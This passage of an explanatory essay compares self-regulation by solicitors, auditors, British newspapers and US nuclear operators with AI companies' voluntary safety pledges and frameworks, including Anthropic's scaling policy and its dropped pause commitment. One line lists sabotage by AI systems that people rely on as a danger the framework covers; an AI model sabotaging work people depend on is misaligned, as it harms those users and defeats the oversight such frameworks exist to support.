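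The SRA investigates misconduct by solicitors and can impose some penalties itself, but it must take the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which has the power to strike a solicitor off. The tribunal is legally separate from the SRA, so it is more independent of the prosecutor than the doctors' tribunal is of the GMC. But a panel normally consists of two solicitors and one lay member. Clementi had seen little wrong with discipline and left it mostly alone, so solicitors still hold a majority on these panels, though they have lost it on the board that writes the rules.

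### Independence and cost

Lawyers' main objection to outside regulation is that they often act against the government. A solicitor may be suing a ministry, and a barrister may be defending someone the state is prosecuting. If ministers controlled the regulator, they could make work difficult for lawyers who opposed the government effectively. This concern was one of Clementi's reasons for rejecting Model A.

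He replied that the old system was less independent than lawyers supposed. Ministers could already approve or call in some of the professions' rules, and oversight was divided among several government departments, a senior judge and, for notaries, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Moving these powers to a board with published objectives would take most of them away from politicians. This was a good answer about powers but a weaker one about appointments, because the Lord Chancellor appoints the LSB's chair and most of its members after consulting the Lord Chief Justice, the country's most senior judge. The Lord Chancellor must also agree the levy that funds the board.

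The argument continues in a milder form. Lloyd wants the ministry to take a "more robust and active approach" to the LSB but stay out of its day-to-day decisions. A minister with a grudge against lawyers could abuse a closer relationship, though Lloyd also wants more of it to be public, which would make abuse easier to spot.

Several people told Clementi that Model A would be more expensive, but none of them supplied figures. He commissioned estimates from the accountants Ernst & Young, which covered training, rule-making and enforcement but left out complaints and discipline. The estimates were about £46 million a year for the existing system, £47 million for Model A and £50.5 million for Model B+. Model B+, the compromise, was the most expensive mainly because it included about £4.5 million for the LSB. Clementi did not think the differences were large enough to decide the choice of model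 in an industry with revenue of more than £18 billion.

The LSB's budget for 2025–26 was £5.7 million, or about £29 for each lawyer. Prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since 2004, so the board costs less in real terms than Clementi expected. Lloyd heard complaints about value for money, and he proposed that the LSB drop its less useful work and keep the same budget. He also pointed to the cost of regulatory failure. The SRA's compensation fund, which repays clients when a solicitor misuses their money, costs about £40 million a year, seven times the LSB's budget.

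### Axiom Ince and SSB Group

Two law firms collapsed within four months, testing the new system. Axiom Ince had grown quickly by buying other firms. According to the Legal Services Board's *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*, its owner held several of the firm's key compliance posts, so its internal checks depended heavily on the person who most needed checking. SSB Group, in Sheffield, ran large numbers of "no win, no fee" claims, many of them about badly installed cavity wall insulation. It had borrowed heavily to fund them, according to the Board's *LSB to act after review finds SRA failed to protect consumers*. Clients who had expected to pay nothing if they lost faced demands for substantial legal costs.

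In both cases the LSB commissioned an independent review of the SRA from Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that the SRA does not regulate.

| | Axiom Ince | SSB Group |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | October 2023 | January 2024 |
| Losses | About £60 million of client money missing, and about 1,400 jobs lost | Debts of more than £200 million, and clients pursued for costs |
| Review of the SRA published | October 2024 | October 2025 |
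| LSB's action | Binding directions, May 2025 | Public censure and mandatory performance targets, March 2026 |
| Time from collapse to action | 19 months | 26 months |

The two sums measure different things. The £60 million at Axiom Ince belonged to clients, though the Law Society's *Independent review finds SRA handling of Axiom Ince inadequate and ineffective* puts the figure at around £64 million. SSB's debts were mostly loans, and the total is a poor measure of what its clients lost.

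Carson McDowell found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently in the Axiom Ince case. The SRA at first refused to apologise. When the Legal Services Board issued its directions, the Lord Chancellor told the SRA "to take accountability" for its failings, according to Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*.

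The SSB case is more troubling because the SRA received more than 100 reports of concern about the firm between January 2019 and March 2024. The Legal Services Board listed six failings by the SRA, including repeated delay, staff not sharing what they knew, too much reliance on SSB's own information and too little use of its legal powers. This time the SRA apologised and promised reforms.

The failings in that list look more like those of a badly run organisation than like solicitors protecting solicitors, although relying on the firm's own account might reflect some deference. The SRA also had a lay majority. Separation had dealt with the conflict that Clementi identified, but the SRA still needed staff who could recognise a dangerous firm and were willing to act. There is no evidence that the Law Society would have done better under the old system, and its record on complaints suggests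 it would not have.

Formal compliance is also a poor guide to whether the SRA has improved. The consultants Berkeley Partnership found that it had "largely met" its commitments under the Axiom Ince directions, but they wanted evidence that the changes worked in practice. But a September 2026 review of a third failure, PM Law, concluded that the SRA had held the information it needed to act long before the group collapsed (Rose, 2026, *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law*).

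Clementi recommended in 2004 that regulators pay more attention to firms and less to individual lawyers. Twenty-two years later, the SRA is proposing to do so in its draft strategy for 2027–30, under which it would supervise risks in firms and the wider market in addition to its work on individuals (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*).

### The overseer under review

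In July 2026 the Ministry of Justice published Lloyd's review of the LSB's own performance. Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, concluded that the board had "lost its way". It had checked each regulator's performance every year, but its assessments of the SRA did not convey how serious the problems were. The people he consulted thought the process relied too much on paperwork. Some also said the LSB had offered reassurance for too long and then moved abruptly to its strongest powers. Monisha Shah, the LSB's chair, accepted the board's share of responsibility for the failure to protect consumers (Legal Services Board, 2026).

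Lloyd also thought the LSB had spent too much time on policy, such as work on lawsuits that rich claimants use to silence critics. The professional bodies had been saying the same. The Law Society's *Legal Services Board public bodies review* (2026) urged the board in March to concentrate on its core oversight role. These bodies have an interest in a less ambitious overseer, but Lloyd, who agreed with them, was an independent reviewer with a background in consumer rights.

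The House of Commons justice committee went further in November. It described the LSB as "an underpowered oversight regulator" trying to hold eight regulators to account, and suggested replacing them all with a single regulator, as Rose (2026) reported in *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*. "Underpowered" describes the LSB's staffing better than its legal powers, since it can direct and censure a regulator and has done both to the SRA. The single regulator would concentrate on risky activities rather than professional titles, an idea the legal academic Stephen Mayson has long promoted. The proposal is close to Clementi's Model A, which he rejected largely because he could build on the existing bodies.

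The Bar Council opposes a single regulator. Its chair, Kirsty Brimelow, argued that the public trusts professional titles and that a merger would disperse specialist knowledge (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). CILEX, the body for legal executives, called the present framework "no longer fit for purpose", while the Law Society did not commit itself.

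The government has not chosen a model. Rose (2026) reported in *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation* that on 5 November the Ministry of Justice accepted all of Lloyd's recommendations. It also promised a comprehensive review of legal regulation based on two principles, consumer protection and independence from government. Lloyd wanted a new framework ready by 2029 so that the next Parliament could introduce it, but the ministry said the work was too large and complex for it to commit fully to that date.

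## Auditors, newspapers and nuclear operators, where scandal led to different endings

Lawyers lost self-regulation without a great scandal, but some other groups have kept it after one. Auditors in the United States and Britain, British newspapers and American nuclear operators all had a disaster that their own controls had failed to prevent. Each time, somebody proposed stronger supervision, but only American auditors quickly lost their powers to a new regulator.

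| | US auditors | UK auditors | British newspapers | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Collapse of BHS, 2016, and Carillion, January 2018 | Phone-hacking revelations, July 2011 | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 |
| Inquiry | Hearings in Congress | Kingman review, December 2018, and three others | Leveson inquiry, November 2012 | Kemeny commission, October 1979 |
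| Proposal | An oversight board outside the profession's control | A new regulator with statutory powers | An industry body that outsiders would approve, with legal costs for publishers that stayed out | Industry inspections alongside a reformed government regulator |
| Result | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002 | Government dropped the bill, January 2026 | Costs rule passed in April 2013, never in force, repealed in May 2024 | Operators founded their own inspection body, December 1979 |
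| Time from trigger | 8 months | 8 years from Carillion, with no Act | 21 months to the Act, nearly 13 years to its repeal | 9 months |

### American auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors who cannot inspect the books themselves. The company pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset it. In the 1970s, when Congress was considering whether to regulate accountants, their professional institute, the AICPA, proposed that the profession regulate itself instead. From 1977 it ran a peer review system in which accountants from one firm tested another firm's quality controls. A Public Oversight Board of five people from outside the profession oversaw the reviews, but the AICPA funded the board's $5.2 million budget, according to CFO magazine.

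The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after manipulating its accounts. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former board members speak out against legislative effort to eliminate PCAOB*. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and later destroyed documents about its work for the company. At about the same time, Deloitte, another large firm, passed Andersen in a peer review. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

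The old system broke down before Congress had passed any law. On 17 January 2002 Harvey Pitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, announced a plan for a new board more independent of the profession. The Public Oversight Board had heard an outline of the plan shortly beforehand from leaders of the profession it was supposed to oversee. Three days after Pitt's announcement, it voted unanimously to close because the plan had no place for it, as its chairman Bowsher (2002) told Pitt. It closed on 1 May, according to its *Annual Report* (2002).

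The replacement Pitt proposed was a private body under the SEC, and the agency was still proposing it in the Federal Register (2002) in early July. In Congress, the House had passed the weaker of two rival bills in April, and a Senate committee approved the stronger one in June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate then passed the stronger bill unanimously, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law on 30 July. Congress would probably have passed a law because of Enron alone, but WorldCom seems to have determined how strict it was.

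The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, sets their standards and penalises them. Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the board a cornerstone of the reform. The SEC appoints its five members, and the Act allows only two of them to be accountants. The profession went almost directly from regulating itself to answering to an independent regulator.

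Keeping that regulator has been harder than creating it. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to strike down the board but made it easier for the SEC to dismiss its members. A White House budget plan proposed moving the board's work into the SEC from 2022, which was projected to save up to $580 million by 2030 (Accounting Today, *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*). Congress did not adopt the proposal.

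A more serious attempt followed in 2025, when Republicans on a House committee won a 30–22 vote to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). They wanted to do this through a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* describes how the Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who interprets its rules, stopped them. The board survived on a point of procedure, which gives it little protection against a later Congress.

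The SEC has since changed the PCAOB without abolishing it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's head in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC replaced her with a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The board cut its 2026 budget by 9 per cent, to $362.1 million, and its members' pay by roughly half (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*). In August 2026 it was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

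Observers expect the PCAOB's new leaders to reflect more of the auditors' views, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB welcomes new chair, board members amid historic pay cuts*. Some of the evidence that the board is retreating is weak. It completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before, but this was the lowest number only since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. The board is also still active, and in November 2026 it split its enforcement division into five specialised units, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026). Even so, the profession has regained some influence, though not self-regulation.

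### British auditors

British auditors also faced two corporate failures close together. BHS, a chain of department stores, collapsed in 2016, about a year after the audit firm PwC approved its accounts and its owner sold it for £1. Carillion, a construction company that also ran services for the government, collapsed in January 2018. It had £7 billion in liabilities, only £29 million in cash and 42,000 employees, according to a Commons debate in Parallel Parliament (2018). The auditor KPMG had approved Carillion's accounts every year for 19 years.

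*Carillion* (2018), a joint report by the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Work and Pensions Committees, called Carillion's history "a story of recklessness, hubris and greed". It blamed the directors first, but also criticised the auditors and their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

The government had already asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. His conclusions, in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), suggest that the FRC had never fully become a regulator. It had no meaningful basis in statute, and companies provided part of its funding voluntarily, which Kingman thought might discourage it from acting against them. It sometimes found board and council members through the alumni networks of the largest audit firms. Between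 2016 and 2018, it advertised only one of 21 vacancies in the national press.

A 2016 government direction also required the FRC to delegate to industry bodies "to the maximum extent possible". As a result, Kingman wrote, some of the most important firms in the economy were still regulated "in effect, by their trade association". He recommended replacing the FRC with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. The new body would have legal powers, a compulsory levy and a board of public appointees that did not try to represent interest groups.

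The government delayed this plan for seven years without rejecting it. Three more reviews of auditing were complete by the end of 2019 (Solicitors Journal, *Government scraps audit reform*), and ministers consulted on a large package of reforms in 2021. In November 2023 they left the legislation out of their programme, which the FRC's chief executive called "disappointing" (Williams, 2023). A new Labour government promised a draft bill in 2024 (The Independent, *Long-awaited audit reforms in King’s Speech to help avoid big company failures*), then postponed it in July 2025 with no clear timetable (Linklaters, *ARGA delayed again*).

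The government finally abandoned its audit reform legislation on 19 January 2026. The minister responsible gave three reasons in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (McDougall, 2026): some of the reforms would raise companies' costs when the priority was growth, auditing had improved since Carillion, and Parliament had little time. A week earlier, the FRC's chief executive had urged ministers to act before another scandal, according to Board Agenda's *Ditching audit reform risks UK reputation* (2026).

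The second reason has some substance. In December 2022 the FRC took over from the professional bodies the registration of firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers, so the self-regulation Kingman criticised shrank without a new Act. The government's candidate to chair the FRC, Dame Jayne-Anne Gadhia, told MPs that it had carried out about 55 of the 56 or so Kingman recommendations that applied to it. She was repeating a count from the FRC's chief executive and warned that she might have the numbers wrong. The count also gives a minor change in procedure the same weight as a new legal power. She confirmed at the same hearing, according to Beyond the Vote's transcript, that the FRC's funding and access to data were still voluntary.

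Supporters of the bill replied with research from Sheffield University, which found that auditors had given no warning before three-quarters of major British corporate collapses since 2010. The figure appears in Chartered IIA's *Moving the Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill forward* (2025), a lobbying paper from the institute for internal auditors. The figure is worrying, but most of the period predates the FRC's improvements, and a stronger regulator would not necessarily have made auditors better at predicting failure.

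Ministers made the whole audit reform bill easier to drop by combining a fairly uncontroversial change of regulator with duties that businesses would have to pay for. The bill would also have made company directors more accountable for their reports and redefined which companies count as being of public interest. Resistance from auditors is a poor explanation for the bill's abandonment. ICAEW, the largest of the accountants' professional bodies in England, said it could not hide its disappointment and asked ministers to give the FRC the tools it needed (ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026)).

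McDougall retained one commitment, to give the FRC a proper statutory footing when parliamentary time allows, and repeated it in February (Parallel Parliament's *Audit and Corporate Governance* (2026)). In September the government consulted on simpler company reporting, but the proposals listed in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026) did not include a new audit regulator. News came on 30 November that the Treasury had also dropped a plan to regulate actuaries by statute and would keep the FRC's voluntary arrangement (Professional Pensions' *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (2026)). Kingman had said the FRC had "responsibility without power" over actuaries.

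### British newspapers

Newspapers had survived several threats of regulation before the phone-hacking scandal. In 1990 an official committee gave them a last chance to make self-regulation work, and publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission the next year. The commission handled complaints about inaccurate or intrusive stories, but it could not fine anyone and had little ability to investigate.

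In January 2007 a court jailed a reporter from the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, and a private investigator for listening to other people's voicemail messages. The paper blamed one rogue reporter. When *The Guardian* reported in 2009 that hacking had been far more common, the Press Complaints Commission investigated and found no new evidence that anyone had misled it. In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the tabloid had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, while she was missing. The tabloid's owner closed it within a week, and the government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson.

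In November 2012, Leveson concluded that the commission had failed and was not really a regulator. He recommended that publishers set up their own body, with no serving editors on its board, rather than have a state regulator like the GMC. A second organisation would check every few years that the body was independent and effective. Membership would be voluntary, but the courts would give publishers a financial reason to join.

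Ministers disliked the idea of governing the press by Act of Parliament, so the main parties put the checking body, the Press Recognition Panel, under a royal charter. Parliament put the financial incentive to join an approved regulator into section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The loser in an English court usually pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined an approved regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs in a libel case, even if it won. A newspaper that had joined would have been protected from paying the costs of people who sued it after refusing to use its regulator's cheap arbitration scheme.

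Most large publishers refused to seek approval. In 2014 they replaced the Press Complaints Commission with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which covers most national newspapers and has never applied to the panel for recognition. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed outside both systems and handle complaints themselves. A smaller regulator, Impress, won recognition in 2016, but its members are mainly small and local publishers.

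IPSO is stronger than its predecessor. Most of its board members come from outside the industry, it can require a newspaper to print a correction, and it can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systematic failures. It imposed no fines in its first ten years, which could mean that standards had improved or that IPSO was reluctant to punish the publishers that fund it.

Section 40 never took effect because no minister signed the order needed to bring it into force. The Conservatives promised to repeal it in their 2017 manifesto. In 2018 they cancelled the second part of Leveson's inquiry, which would have examined relations between journalists and the police. Parliament repealed section 40 in the Media Act 2024.

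The argument from press freedom deserves more weight than critics of the newspapers usually give it. Journalists investigate the same politicians who would design or amend a system of press regulation. A government that could raise a hostile newspaper's costs would have a reason to do so, and readers might never learn which stories the paper had decided not to print. Section 40 added to this risk, because a rich claimant could have used it to threaten a small paper with ruinous costs over a true story. The worst conduct in the scandal was also already a crime. The police had seized evidence of many more victims in 2006 and done little with it, so better policing might have stopped the hacking without a new regulator.

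Leveson's supporters answered that the panel would judge only the regulator, not individual stories, and that changing the charter would take a two-thirds vote in both Houses of Parliament. Ireland had recognised its press council by statute since 2009, and several British publishers had joined it with their Irish editions. These points are a good answer to the claim that any legal recognition amounts to state control, but a much weaker defence of making a newspaper pay for a case it has won.

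Politicians' self-interest probably mattered too. Leveson found that politicians of all parties had grown too close to the press, and a party leader who imposed regulation on newspapers could expect hostile coverage before the next election. Doctors and auditors can lobby ministers, but they don't reach millions of voters every day as newspapers do. It is hard to tell how much of the politicians' concern for press freedom was principle and how much was fear of bad coverage, since both led to the same decision.

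### American nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Operators at a plant in Ohio had at first made the same mistake when a similar valve stuck open there eighteen months earlier, but the warning from that incident never reached the control room at Three Mile Island.

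Utility companies saw that an accident at the worst-run plant could destroy public support for all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described them as "hostages of each other". The companies were already planning a joint safety body when President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, recommended in October 1979 that the industry set and police its own standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began work that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

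INPO's inspections are a stricter form of peer review than the accountants had. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, look for weaknesses and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Operators want their competitors' plants graded honestly because an accident at any of them would hurt the other operators too. Before Enron, an audit firm had less to fear from another firm's failure and might even win some of its clients.

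INPO's leaders present the grades privately at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, who have the power to act on them. An executive with a poorly run plant learns its grade in front of his peers. Many of these executives had backgrounds in law or finance and knew little about reactors. Embarrassment gave them a reason to learn about reactors or at least to find a better plant manager.

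Operators also face financial pressure from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurance company they own that pays for damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else will pay for an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance improves safety only where the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect, which is most likely for catastrophic accidents that ordinary market pressure does too little to prevent. A mutual insurer has a good reason to reduce losses, since its owners pay for each other's accidents.

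A government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up this system. It licenses plants, keeps its own inspectors at them and can shut them down. It also requires operators to carry more than $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up a reactor after an accident. INPO is formally an industry body that members may leave, but leaving is almost impossible in practice because an operator that left would have trouble insuring its plant and keeping its licence.

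The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the government. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. With the plant shut and losing money, INPO's president told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

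The safety record improved greatly. In 1980, American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each, and by the late 1990s a typical reactor had one or none a year. Over the same two decades, their output rose from about 56 per cent of its potential to 88 per cent. The United States has had no other accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, engineers gained experience with the reactors, and competition in electricity markets in the 1990s rewarded plants that ran without interruption. No similar group of American plants stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. INPO probably helped, because it spread lessons between companies that had not been sharing them. But neither INPO nor the NRC noticed in time the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant where the valve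 had stuck in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

INPO also keeps its grades and reports from the public. Defenders say employees speak more frankly to inspectors when journalists and lawyers cannot read the results, and a federal appeals court in 1992 let the NRC withhold INPO reports on similar grounds. As a result, people who live near a plant cannot check whether INPO is being too lenient with it and have to rely on the NRC, which publishes its own assessments.

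### What differed

The size of the harm does not explain the four endings. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to the most demanding system of self-regulation, while Carillion's collapse put thousands of people out of work and led to no new regulator.

Timing explains more of the difference. WorldCom confessed while Congress had a strong bill ready to pass. British ministers commissioned several reviews of auditing, and by the time they had a package ready for Parliament, the anger over Carillion had faded and auditors had improved enough to weaken the case for it. The laws also differed in how much they left to later governments. Sarbanes–Oxley gave the SEC until 28 October 2002 to appoint the new board, but section 40 of Britain's Crime and Courts Act 2013 let ministers decide when it would take effect, and later ministers did not want it.

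The industries also had different defences against regulation. Newspapers had a serious constitutional objection and could reach voters directly. American accountants had neither advantage, and their overseer had just resigned. British auditors did not oppose a stronger regulator, but the companies they audited would have had to pay for other measures in the legislation.

Nuclear operators had the strongest reason to police each other, because an accident at any one of them could ruin the rest. They also had a government regulator that could close a plant. Their self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), added to that regulator's work, whereas the accountants had set up peer review to keep Congress from creating a regulator.

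## AI companies' safety frameworks and pledges, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 the leading AI companies made voluntary pledges to governments, wrote their own safety frameworks and let outsiders check some of the results on terms the companies set. They mostly had neither an inspection body like the nuclear industry's INPO nor a government regulator to back one up, although a few states have begun to require published frameworks.

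### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the signatories promised to let outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments.

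Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

At least eight companies had published a framework by the deadline, according to a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had also signed in Seoul. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged both to publish a full framework. A further accord with the White House followed in September 2026.

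The companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. It publishes technical reports on how to apply safety frameworks and lets members share information about risks. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) compares the forum with FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. Unlike FINRA, the forum has no legal authority or government oversight, and membership is voluntary. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined when Thomas wrote.

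### How one framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Its current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. The last has been the most important in 2026. If AI speeds up AI research, the other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

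Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

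"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

To double the overall pace of AI progress, researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times, but calls this very uncertain. Computing power would keep growing at its old rate, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra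 raises this to about ten because the easier ideas would run out sooner.

Anthropic uses an index of benchmark scores, staff surveys and tests on research tasks to find out whether it has reached the threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best of the task tests have saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative. The company sets out its conclusions in risk reports, the second of which ran to 186 pages.

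Anthropic's plan for itself once it meets the threshold includes ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical AI development, and a risk report that at least one disinterested outside expert has reviewed. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state's spies could not steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them for that purpose. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

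Anthropic's own staff make these judgements. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and help to choose its directors.

Anthropic's trustees are the nearest equivalent to the GMC's lay members. In April 2026 the company gave them the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. As of Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, they had not requested a review of it. The founders and employees together could also overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The GMC's lay members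 do not face this limit on their independence.

Other companies' arrangements are no more independent. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to score the sixteen companies that had signed. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

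Scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for this average, but its scores for individual companies are too low to produce that figure.) The signatories did best on watermarking, at 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

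A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company with good security has some reason to keep the details private. Some signatories barely develop models and had few weights to protect. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies broke them.

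For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-.

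The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and some of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so another panel might have given higher grades. Its factual findings are easier to check than its grades. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

### How a company changes its own rule

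Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It records each change on its website, which makes its revisions unusually easy to follow.

Some changes to the frameworks followed a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The longer interval may do that, but a doctor who misses a revalidation deadline can't lengthen the revalidation cycle.

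Other changes came shortly before a rule would have applied. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, and eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pause commitment from the new version of its safety framework. The company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

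Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not stop others from developing their models. But every competitor can make the same argument, and it is most persuasive when the race is closest, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If two companies each wait for the other to be careful, both may end up less careful than they would like.

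Anthropic retained some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The conditional commitments would be worth more if someone could verify what the competitors were doing. UK doctors do not have this problem, because a General Medical Council rule binds all of them.

### METR's reviews and the November announcement

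METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found inadequate the evidence Anthropic had given for its claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and broad questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the claim only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

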